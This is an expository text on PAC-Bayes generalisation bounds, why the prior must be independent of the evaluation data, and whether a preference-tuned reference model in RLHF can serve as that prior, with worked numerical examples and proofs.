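# Data-Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds and Reference Models Tuned on the Same Human Feedback

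## PAC-Bayes bounds and preference-trained language models

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that limit how far a learned predictor's true error can exceed its measured error on a finite set of examples. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions in every such theorem, a prior and a posterior, although neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. The limit depends mainly on how far the posterior is from the prior, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

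In preference training, a stage in making language models, developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model toward the preferred kind. They also apply a penalty that grows as the model departs from an earlier version, the reference model. This penalty is also a KL divergence, and some writers call the reference model a prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes how the reference "acts as a language prior and a trust region". It is much less clear whether the reference model can serve as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound.

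### True risk and measured risk

Let $h$ be a predictor, such as a spam filter, whose loss on each example is between 0 and 1. For a plain classifier, the loss is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. The *true risk* of $h$, $L_D(h)$, is its average loss over the distribution $D$ that examples come from. We can't compute the true risk because we don't know $D$, but we can compute the *measured risk*, $L_S(h)$, which is the average loss on a sample $S$ of $m$ examples. Most papers call this the empirical risk. These $m$ examples are the *evaluation data*. Part of the appeal of PAC-Bayes theory is that developers can also train the predictor on them, so they don't need to set any labelled examples aside.

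If someone picked $h$ before looking at $S$, the two risks will usually be close. The difficulty is that learning means picking $h$ because it did well on the data, and the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them did well by luck. The classical remedy is to count candidates. With $M$ of them, and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the true risk of every candidate is at most its measured risk plus

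$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln (M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a small example in which the best of 100 classifiers is wrong on 26% of 1,000 test examples. With 95% confidence, its true risk is at most 32.2%. The same formula would give 29.9% for a single classifier with the same error rate, so choosing among 100 raises the bound by a little over two percentage points.

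Counting works badly for neural networks. Alquier's other case is a toy network with about a million weights, each +1 or −1, that fits 10,000 training images perfectly. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks, and the formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the error rate. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is true but uninformative. Such a bound is called *vacuous*.

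### Priors, posteriors and the KL divergence

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count with two probability distributions over predictors. Someone chooses the *prior* $P$ before looking at the evaluation data, and a learning algorithm produces the *posterior* $Q$ after looking at the data. The guarantee covers a *randomised predictor*, which answers each new input using a predictor drawn from $Q$. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, calls this the Gibbs classifier and stresses that it makes a fresh draw for every prediction. Its true risk $L_D(Q)$ and measured risk $L_S(Q)$ are the averages of the individual predictors' risks under $Q$.

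The terms "prior" and "posterior" mislead people who know Bayesian statistics. The prior "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs" (van Erven, 2014, *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*), and the posterior can be any distribution that depends on the data, whatever method produced it. A bad prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

The distance between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

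the expected log ratio of $Q$ to $P$ under $Q$, in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives weight to predictors that $P$ rules out entirely. Suppose $P$ spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 predictors and training settles on exactly one. The divergence is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats. Had $P$ already given that predictor half of its weight, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the same sum to language models: a developer who compares $M$ saved versions of a model on the evaluation sample and keeps one of them pays $\ln M$ nats for the choice, if the prior was uniform.

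For networks with continuous weights, the prior $P$ and the posterior are commonly both Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. The bound is therefore tighter when the prior is centred close to where training will end up. The obvious way to find such a centre is to use data, but $P$ must not depend on the evaluation data.

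### Maurer's bound

Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the version that will serve as the standard form here. In the notation of *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), it is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The lower-case kl on the left is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability $q$ and one with probability $p$:

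$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\,\big(\ln q-\ln p\big)+(1-q)\,\big(\ln(1-q)-\ln(1-p)\big).$$

It measures how badly a measured error rate $q$ fits a true error rate $p$.

Suppose we choose any prior $P$ without using the evaluation data and draw $m \ge 8$ independent examples from $D$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over that draw, the inequality holds for every posterior $Q$ at once. The learner can therefore look at the data first and then choose $Q$ by any method. With $\delta=0.05$, the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails for some $Q$ is at most 5%.

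To bound the true risk, one searches for the largest $p$ whose kl from the measured risk stays within the right-hand side, which a computer does instantly. Suppose a randomised classifier errs on 5% of 10,000 evaluation examples, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the posterior lies 100 nats from the prior. Then $\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$ is $\ln 4000$, or 8.3, and the right-hand side is $108.3/10{,}000$, or 0.0108. The largest $p$ that fits is 8.9%, so the true risk is at most 8.9% with 95% confidence.

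If only the KL divergence changes, the ceiling rises from 5.9% at zero nats to 20.7% at 1,000 nats and 99.998% at 100,000 nats, which is vacuous for practical purposes. The ceiling depends mainly on the number of nats per example, so 1,000 nats with 100,000 examples bring it back down to 8.7%. Most work in this field therefore tries to make $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ small. The remaining term, which contains a square root and $\delta$, hardly matters once the divergence is large.

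PAC-Bayes theory began with Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, and McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, who wanted to use knowledge about the task in the prior while keeping a guarantee that holds even if that knowledge is wrong. Seeger's report bounds the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions, with a $\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}$ term that Maurer later replaced with $\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}$. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, rebuilt the theory with tools from statistical mechanics and studied priors that depend on the unknown true risk.

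The refinements make the bound usefully tighter. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, proved a simpler bound that adds a square-root term to the measured risk, much as the counting formula does. For the classifier above, at 100 nats, McAllester's bound is 12.6% and Maurer's is 8.9%. If the classifier had made no errors on the evaluation data, McAllester's bound would be 7.6% and Maurer's would be 1.1%.

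For a long time, PAC-Bayes bounds were uninformative for large neural networks, because the networks' posteriors lay too far from any prior that people could write down in advance. Alquier dates the change to 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for practical networks. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), which applies PAC-Bayes bounds to learning from human feedback, points to non-vacuous results for language models with billions of parameters. It is therefore reasonable to ask what it would take for such a bound to cover a model trained on preferences.

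### How preference training works

Given a prompt $x$, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. When developers optimise the model for some goal, they call it the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y\mid x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides the usual optimisation procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three phases.

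The first is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers continue training the model on good examples of the task, such as answers people wrote to sample prompts, until it responds in roughly the right way.

Next comes the *reward model*. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to each of many prompts, and human *raters* mark the better one. These labelled pairs are the *preference data*. From them developers fit a second model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, usually on the assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

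$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either one. If one response scores a point higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Tang and colleagues define the reward model's *error* on a response as the score it gives minus the response's true value, and note that pairwise labels typically do not reveal this error directly.

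In the last phase developers optimise the policy. They look for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

that is, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over prompts. The number $\beta$ sets how tightly the reference holds the policy.

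This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted toward high-scoring responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives A 90% and B 10%, and B scores one point higher. The best policy gives B about 23% with $\beta=1$ and about 94% with $\beta=0.2$. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its score. In practice there are far too many possible responses to compute the best policy directly, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning.

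The penalty is used mainly because the reward model only approximates human judgment. The preference data cover responses like those the fine-tuned model produces, and the scores become unreliable for responses far from these. Without the penalty, optimising the policy for reward will lead it to responses that the reward model scores too highly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two further purposes, keeping responses varied and making the optimisation problem well-posed.

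The reference is almost always the supervised fine-tuned model, which stays fixed throughout preference training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most used for this phase, originally measured departure from the model at the previous training step, not from a fixed starting model. The paper also criticises researchers for paying little attention to which model should be the reference.

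Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranging the exact solution above lets $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference serve as the reward, so developers can train the policy on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. The reference model is still the denominator of every ratio.

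### A reference model that looks like a prior

The KL penalty resembles PAC-Bayes in more than notation. McAllester showed that, for a finite set of predictors, the posterior with the best guarantee under his 2003 bound is the prior reweighted by an exponential of the measured risk. The best policy under the KL penalty is the reference reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Both methods fix a starting distribution, use data to move away from it, and penalize the divergence in nats, although the PAC-Bayes divergence compares distributions over predictors and the KL penalty compares distributions over responses. Tang and colleagues use both a prior and a reference policy in a single theorem but keep them separate. The prior is over the model's parameters and must be independent of the evaluation prompts and the responses sampled for them, while the reference policy appears inside the penalty.

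A PAC-Bayes prior has to be independent of the evaluation data, but reference models rarely come with that assurance. Developers have often already tuned them on human feedback, sometimes from the same raters who later supply the comparisons, and sometimes on the preference data itself. If such a model serves as the prior, does a bound computed on those comparisons still hold, and if not, can it be repaired? This is separate from whether the trained model gives good answers, since a model can work well without anyone having a valid bound for it, and a valid bound on its error can be as high as 99.998%.

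## Why the prior must not depend on the evaluation data

The proof of Maurer's bound uses the prior's independence from the evaluation data in only one step. Examining the step shows what fails when someone tunes the prior on that data, and how much larger the bound must be to hold again.

### The proof

Take a predictor $h$ and define

$$f(h)=m\,\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(h)\,\|\,L_D(h)\big),$$

the mismatch between its measured and true risk, multiplied by the number of evaluation examples. It is zero when the two risks agree. For a predictor that is no better than a coin flip but happens to get 1,000 examples out of 1,000 right, it is $1000\ln 2$, or about 693.

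Step 1 concerns one predictor, picked before anyone draws the sample. Maurer proved that, for $m\ge 8$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{f(h)}\big]\le 2\sqrt m.$$

With 1,000 examples, the average of $e^{f(h)}$ over all possible samples is therefore at most about 63. The average stays this small even though $e^{f(h)}$ can reach $e^{693}$, about $10^{301}$, because samples that produce large values are correspondingly rare. For example, the coin-flip predictor has a chance of $2^{-1000}$ of getting everything right, and $e^{f(h)}$ is then $2^{1000}$, so this event adds exactly 1 to the average. For any number of errors $k$, the chance of making $k$ errors multiplied by the value of $e^{f(h)}$ at $k$ errors is never more than 1, whatever the true risk. Since there are $m+1$ possible counts, the average can't exceed $m+1$, and Maurer's more careful sum lowers this bound to $2\sqrt m$.

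Step 2 averages over the prior. The inequality holds for each $h$ separately, so it also holds on average when we draw $h$ from $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{f(h)}\big]\le 2\sqrt m.$$

But a developer has one sample and many candidate predictors, so the useful statement has the two averages the other way round:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big]\le 2\sqrt m.$$

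This swap is valid because the prior does not depend on the data, as Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) note in their own proof in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, a survey of bounds for decision-making problems. If $P$ changes with the sample, the second expression averages over different predictors for each sample, and these may be the ones that have low error on that sample by chance. The inequality for a single predictor chosen in advance does not bound that average.

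Step 3 is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and its average is at most $A$, it exceeds $A/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample we actually draw satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big]\le \frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}.$$

Step 4 moves from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $f$ and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

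This is the change-of-measure inequality, usually credited to Donsker and Varadhan. It is easiest to see when $P$ is uniform over 1,000 predictors and $Q$ picks just one of them. The average of $e^{f}$ over all 1,000 is at least a thousandth of the chosen predictor's own $e^{f}$, because none of the other terms is negative. Taking logarithms, the chosen predictor's $f$ is at most $\ln 1000$ plus the logarithm of the average, and $\ln 1000$ is the KL divergence in this case. The general proof is one line:

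$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\Big[e^{f(h)-\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}}\Big]\;\ge\;e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

The first inequality comes from rewriting an average under $P$ as a weighted average under $Q$. The second is Jensen's inequality, since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The two sides are equal when $Q$ is $P$ reweighted by $e^{f}$, so in general no smaller term can replace the KL term.

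Steps 3 and 4 together show that the average of $f$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$. Dividing by $m$ gives the right-hand side of Maurer's bound. The left-hand side follows because kl is convex, so the kl between the averaged empirical and true risks is at most the average kl.

The proof also shows why $Q$ may depend on the sample but $P$ may not. $Q$ appears only in step 4, an inequality that holds for every sample and every $Q$, so the learner can choose $Q$ after seeing the sample. $P$ appears inside an average over possible samples, and the proof's bound on that average requires $P$ to be the same for all of them.

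### What the condition allows

The prior $P$ must be statistically independent of the $m$ examples used to compute $L_S(Q)$. People often shorten this to "the prior must not depend on data", which is stricter than necessary. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out that the bound requires only independence from the evaluation sample.

The prior may depend on the distribution $D$. Because $D$ is not random, a prior built from it is the same for every sample, and we can still swap the expectations over the prior and the sample. For example, a prior that favours predictors with low true risk (a localized prior) is valid, although someone who doesn't know $D$ can't write it down.

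The prior may depend on data other than the evaluation sample. Suppose a developer tunes $P$ on a separate, independent set of examples and then draws the evaluation sample. Given that set, $P$ is fixed and the evaluation sample is still a fresh draw, so all four steps work as before. The developer can train the posterior on both sets, but the measured risk and the $m$ in the denominator must come from the evaluation sample alone.

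Whether $P$ meets this condition depends on how it was chosen, so you can't check it by inspecting $P$. Two researchers could write down the same Gaussian over the same weights, one from an earlier experiment and one by fitting it to the evaluation data. The formula would give both the same number, but only the first would have a guarantee. The 95% in the theorem is how often the bound holds over repeated samples with $P$ fixed, and the second researcher's procedure would have produced a different Gaussian for each sample.

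### Memorising random labels

The formula can fail badly even in a simple case. Suppose each example is a number from a huge range and a fair coin decides its label, so every predictor has a true risk of exactly 50%. A developer draws 1,000 examples and builds a lookup table that returns the recorded label for each number in the sample and a random answer for every other number. In PAC-Bayes terms, $Q$ is uniform over all the tables that agree with the sample, and its measured risk is zero.

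Now the developer sets the prior equal to the posterior, so the KL divergence is also zero. With $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side of Maurer's bound is

$$\frac{\ln(2\sqrt{1000}/0.05)}{1000}=0.0071.$$

When the measured risk is zero, $\mathrm{kl}(0\|p)$ is $-\ln(1-p)$, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.71% on the true risk $p$, which is actually 50%. The bound fails on every sample, though the theorem allows failure on at most 5% of them.

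The swap failed because the developer's prior depends on the sample. For any one table picked in advance, the average of $e^{f(h)}$ over samples is at most 63. But this prior contains only tables that fit the sample perfectly, so $f(h)$ is 693 for every table in the prior, on every sample, and the average is $2^{1000}$.

A legitimate prior for the same problem would be uniform over all tables, including those that get the sample wrong. $Q$ gives each table that fits the sample $2^{1000}$ times as much weight as this prior does, so the KL divergence is $1000\ln 2$, or 693 nats, which is $\ln 2$ for each memorised coin flip. The bound is then 50.4%, which is true and about as tight as possible.

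The bound also fails if the table memorises only part of the sample. If the developer builds the table from 500 of the examples, sets prior and posterior equal as before, and evaluates on all 1,000, the measured risk will be around 25% and the formula will give about 30%, but the true risk is still 50%.

Suppose instead that the labels were real, and that the developer had trained a classifier with a true risk of 0.5% that made no mistakes on the 1,000 examples. Setting the prior equal to the posterior would again give 0.71%, and this time the figure would happen to be correct. But the formula gives the same figure for this classifier and the useless table, so the figure isn't evidence that either one has low risk.

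### Entropy-SGD

The same thing can happen by accident, in an algorithm that nobody designed with priors in mind. Chaudhari and colleagues published Entropy-SGD in 2017 as an improvement on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks. SGD looks for weights with a low training loss. Entropy-SGD looks for weights $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss, by maximising a quantity called the local entropy. Up to a constant, this is

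$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P_w}\big[e^{-\tau L_S(w')}\big],$$

where $P_w$ is a Gaussian cloud centred on $w$ and $\tau$ sets how heavily the training loss counts. The motivation was that networks in wide, flat valleys of the loss tend to do better on new data.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, showed what this amounts to. There is a simpler relative of Maurer's bound in which, for a suitable $\tau$, tightening the bound means minimising $L_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\tau$. Apply the change-of-measure inequality with $f=-\tau L_S$. The smallest value that any $Q$ can reach is

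$$-\frac1\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim P}\big[e^{-\tau L_S(w')}\big].$$

If the prior is the Gaussian centred at $w$, this is the negative local entropy, up to a change of scale. Maximising the local entropy over $w$ therefore chooses the prior that minimises the bound on the training data. The bound is evaluated on the same data, so the prior depends on the evaluation data and the theorem no longer applies.

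Dziugaite and Roy then tested whether this matters in practice. They trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In some runs they replaced the labels with coin flips. Existing implementations of Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on the random labels, as did the corresponding posterior, but the true error was 50%, so the bound failed in practice as well as in theory.

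The algorithm overfitted more when its noise setting was lower, which corresponds to a larger $\tau$. At a setting of 0.005 or below, it overfitted random labels. At 0.01, it behaved well on both real and random labels. Chaudhari and colleagues had suggested 0.0001 for MNIST.

With real labels, though, Entropy-SGD had only a small gap between training and test error, and at matching noise levels it beat a noisy version of ordinary SGD. So it was a reasonable way to train a classifier, but its bound was unreliable. Dziugaite and Roy then repaired the bound by adding noise to the updates of the prior's centre, so that the prior depends only weakly on any one example.

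### What dependence costs

A developer can sometimes use the evaluation data to choose a prior if the bound is corrected for the choice, and in some cases the correction is tiny. In the simplest case, the developer writes down $K$ priors before seeing the evaluation data and afterwards uses whichever gives the best bound. If each bound is computed to fail with probability at most $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$, the chance that any of the $K$ bounds fails is at most $\delta$, so the developer can pick freely. This change adds $\ln K$ to the numerator of Maurer's bound.

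For 100 priors, $\ln K$ is 4.6 nats. For the classifier that errs on 5% of 10,000 examples and has a posterior 100 nats from the prior, the extra 4.6 nats raise the bound from 8.9% to 9.0%. If the best of the 100 priors is only 50 nats from the posterior, the bound falls to 7.8%, even with the 4.6 nats included.

You can get the same result without a new theorem by treating the average of the $K$ priors as a single prior, since the KL divergence to that mixture is at most $\ln K$ more than the divergence to any one member. The weights can also be unequal. A prior with weight $p_i$ adds at most $\ln(1/p_i)$, so the list of priors can be infinite as long as the weights add up to 1. Flynn and colleagues note that researchers use this method to choose the width of a Gaussian prior after seeing the data.

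The list of candidate priors must be complete before the evaluation data come in. A developer with 100 old saved models, none of them trained on the evaluation examples, could centre a prior on each, and choosing among them would add $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats to the bound's complexity term. If the developer had trained the 100 models on the evaluation examples, this correction would be far too small, because a different sample would have produced a different list.

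Many PAC-Bayes bounds, though not Maurer's, contain a constant that trades measured risk against the KL term. This constant is subject to the same rule as the prior, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns against "silently taking a post-hoc infimum", meaning quietly reporting whichever value turned out best. van Erven's fix is to commit to a grid of values beforehand. A grid running from 1 to 1,000,000 in steps of 10% has 145 values. Choosing among them adds a penalty of only $\ln 145$, or 5.0 nats, and rounding to the grid inflates the KL and confidence terms by at most 10%.

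For priors that don't come from a list, there is a general result. Write $P_S$ for a prior that depends on the sample in any way at all, and skip the swap. We can still give the troublesome average a name:

$$\xi=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P_S}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

Markov's inequality and the change of measure work exactly as before, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\ln(\xi/\delta)}{m}.$$

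*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) proves this in a more general form. It shows that a data-free prior, like the usual assumptions of independent examples and bounded losses, is used only to bound the exponential moment $\xi$. Under these assumptions, $\xi$ is at most $2\sqrt m$. With any other prior, one has to bound $\xi$ directly.

In the lookup table example, the formula is right if it uses the correct $\xi$. This value is exactly $2^{1000}$, so $\ln\xi$ is 693 nats and the bound is 50.1% instead of 0.71%. By setting the prior equal to the posterior, the developer moved the 693 nats from the KL term into $\xi$, but still used the data-free value of $\xi$.

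In practice we rarely know $\xi$, because it is an average over samples from an unknown distribution. But for some priors it has a provable limit. One example from Rivasplata and colleagues starts from any data-free distribution and multiplies the weight of each predictor by $e^{-\gamma L_S(h)}$, so that predictors with a low measured risk gain weight. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more closely the prior follows the sample. For this prior they showed that

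$$L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+2+\frac{4\gamma}{\sqrt m}+\ln\frac{1+\sqrt e}{\delta}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and the posterior equal to the prior, the true risk is at most 10 percentage points above the measured risk when $\gamma=100$. At $\gamma=1000$ this margin is 46 points, and by $\gamma=2400$ it exceeds 100 points, so the bound is vacuous.

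Random labels show why the allowance has to grow. With lookup tables and 10,000 coin-flip labels, a table drawn from this prior at $\gamma=1000$ still gets about 47.5% of the labels wrong, so it has hardly memorised anything. Even at $\gamma=10{,}000$, it gets 27% wrong. Memorising most of the labels would take a $\gamma$ far beyond the range where the bound gives any information, so the bound, though loose for small $\gamma$, doesn't certify memorisation.

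### Why people want tuned priors

People want data-dependent priors because a prior chosen without data usually lies far from any good posterior. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), which applies PAC-Bayes bounds to reinforcement learning, observes that the independence condition commonly leads people to spread the prior as uniformly as possible over the predictors. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, point out that using the prior itself as the predictor makes the KL divergence zero, but a prior chosen without data typically performs badly.

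*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much weight a prior must give to predictors that do well on the data for the bound to be good. If that weight is $q$, restricting the prior to those predictors gives a posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is $\ln(1/q)$ nats. For a data set of 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST, and a target of at most 1.5% error at $\delta=0.035$, one of Catoni's bounds requires the prior to put a weight of more than $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on predictors with less than 1.65% training error.

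That requirement corresponds to only about 26 nats, but most priors that people can write down without looking at the data come nowhere near meeting it. If the prior labels every image at random, the chance of getting below 1.65% error on MNIST is less than $10^{-50000}$. A posterior concentrated on such predictors therefore has a KL divergence from this prior of more than 115,000 nats, or nearly two per image, and the resulting bound on the error is above 85%.

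Picard-Weibel and colleagues also tried some very generous priors. A prior that already sorts the images perfectly into ten classes and assigns digits to the classes at random puts a weight of $2.8\times10^{-7}$ on the good predictors, which is easily enough. A prior that sorts the images perfectly into 20 groups and labels the groups at random puts only $1.9\times10^{-20}$ on them, which is far too little. Priors that draw the weights of a deep neural network from a Gaussian have a further problem. In the limit of very wide and very deep networks, the output hardly depends on the input, so such a prior puts almost no weight on useful predictors.

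They also proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee any posterior can get depends only on how the measured risk is distributed when we draw predictors from the prior. The size of the network and the way the data was generated matter only through their effect on that distribution. So a prior can't give a good bound for the real labels unless it is more likely to produce predictors that fit them than predictors that fit random labels.

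Picard-Weibel and colleagues see no natural prior for neural networks that lies near good predictors. They mention one partial exception, a 2022 result in which Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds from a data-free prior that favours networks which compress well. Otherwise, the usual way to find a prior near good predictors is to train it. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* states that the prior "must, in essence, predict the posterior", which is hard to do without data or knowledge of the distribution.

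## Localized priors: depending on the distribution but not on the sample

The best valid priors depend on the unknown distribution $D$, so we can't write them down. But to compute the bound, we only need an upper limit on the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior, and for some priors we can prove such a limit without knowing the prior itself.

### The Gibbs prior

Take any distribution $P_0$ over predictors that someone fixed without data, such as a wide Gaussian over a network's weights. The *Gibbs prior* reweights it by true risk:

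$$P^D_\gamma(h)\;\propto\;P_0(h)\,e^{-\gamma L_D(h)}.$$

The number $\gamma\ge 0$ controls how strongly the Gibbs prior favors predictors with low true risk. At $\gamma=0$ the prior is $P_0$. At $\gamma=100$, a predictor with a true risk of 5% has its weight under $P_0$ increased by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, relative to one with a true risk of 10%. As $\gamma$ grows, the weight concentrates on the predictors with the lowest true risk. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where distributions of this form describe systems of particles, with energy in place of risk and $\gamma$ as the inverse temperature. The best policy under the KL penalty also has this form, with reward in place of negative risk.

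Catoni calls the use of such priors localization, because their weight lies near the predictors with low risk. The Gibbs prior is valid because the true risk of each predictor does not depend on the sample.

Replacing the true risk with the measured risk $L_S(h)$ gives the *empirical* Gibbs distribution, $P^S_\gamma$. We can at least approximate this distribution, but it is the sample-dependent prior that Rivasplata and colleagues studied, and it can't be used as a prior without a correction. It is also the posterior that minimises several PAC-Bayes bounds.

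### Catoni's device

Catoni found a way to use the legal prior $P^D_\gamma$ while computing only with the illegal one, $P^S_\gamma$. It is easiest to follow for bounds on the average over samples. In a slightly simplified form, one of Catoni's bounds holds for any fixed prior $P$ and any constant $\lambda$ between 0 and $2m$ chosen in advance:

$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2m}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_S[L_D(Q)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S\Big[L_S(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\lambda}\Big].$$

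We want to use this with $P=P^D_\gamma$. Writing out the definitions of the two KL divergences and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^D_\gamma)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^S_\gamma)+\gamma\big[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)\big]+\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-\gamma L_D}\big]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-\gamma L_S}\big].$$

The two logarithms come from normalizing the two Gibbs distributions. We can't compute the one with $L_D$, but we can drop both. The logarithm of an average exponential is a convex function of the risks, and each predictor's measured risk averages to its true risk over samples. So, by Jensen's inequality, the second logarithm is on average at least as large as the first, and dropping both can only raise the right-hand side.

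That leaves one unknown on the right, $\gamma L_D(Q)$. Since $L_D(Q)$ is the thing we are trying to bound, we can move it to the left and solve. With $\lambda=2\gamma$ and $\gamma<m/2$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[L_D(Q)]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-2\gamma/m}\;\mathbb{E}_S\Big[L_S(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^S_\gamma)}{\gamma}\Big].$$

Neither the true risk nor the unknown prior appears on the right any more.

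If the posterior is $P^S_\gamma$, the KL term disappears. With 10,000 examples, $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and a measured risk of 5%, the bound multiplies the measured risk by 1.25, so the true risk is at most 6.25% on average, whatever the posterior's KL divergence from $P_0$. The unlocalized bound with prior $P_0$ and the best possible $\lambda$ is 9.3% when that divergence is 100 nats, and it is below 6.25% only when the divergence is below 12.5 nats.

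Setting the prior equal to the posterior would remove the KL term without compensating for it, whereas this bound compensates through the factor. In the earlier example of lookup tables and coin-flip labels, the posterior at $\gamma=m/10$ gets 47.5% of the training labels wrong, and the bound is 59%, above the true error of 50%. Even at $\gamma=m/2$, where the factor becomes infinite, the tables get 38% of the training labels wrong. The restriction on $\gamma$ rules out the settings at which a flexible model could memorise its sample.

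### What localization gains

The gain from localization is clearest in a model with $d$ well-behaved parameters. As $\gamma$ increases, the empirical Gibbs posterior narrows in every direction, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt\gamma$. A flat prior doesn't narrow with it, so each tenfold increase in $\gamma$ adds about 1.15 nats per parameter to the KL divergence. A localized prior with half the posterior's $\gamma$ is always $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the posterior, so if the two have the same centre, their KL divergence is about 0.1 nats per parameter at any $\gamma$. The centres differ a little, which adds another constant amount as long as $\gamma/m$ stays fixed. Since people raise $\gamma$ as they get more data, the complexity term shrinks like $d\ln m/m$ with the flat prior and like $d/m$ with the localized prior.

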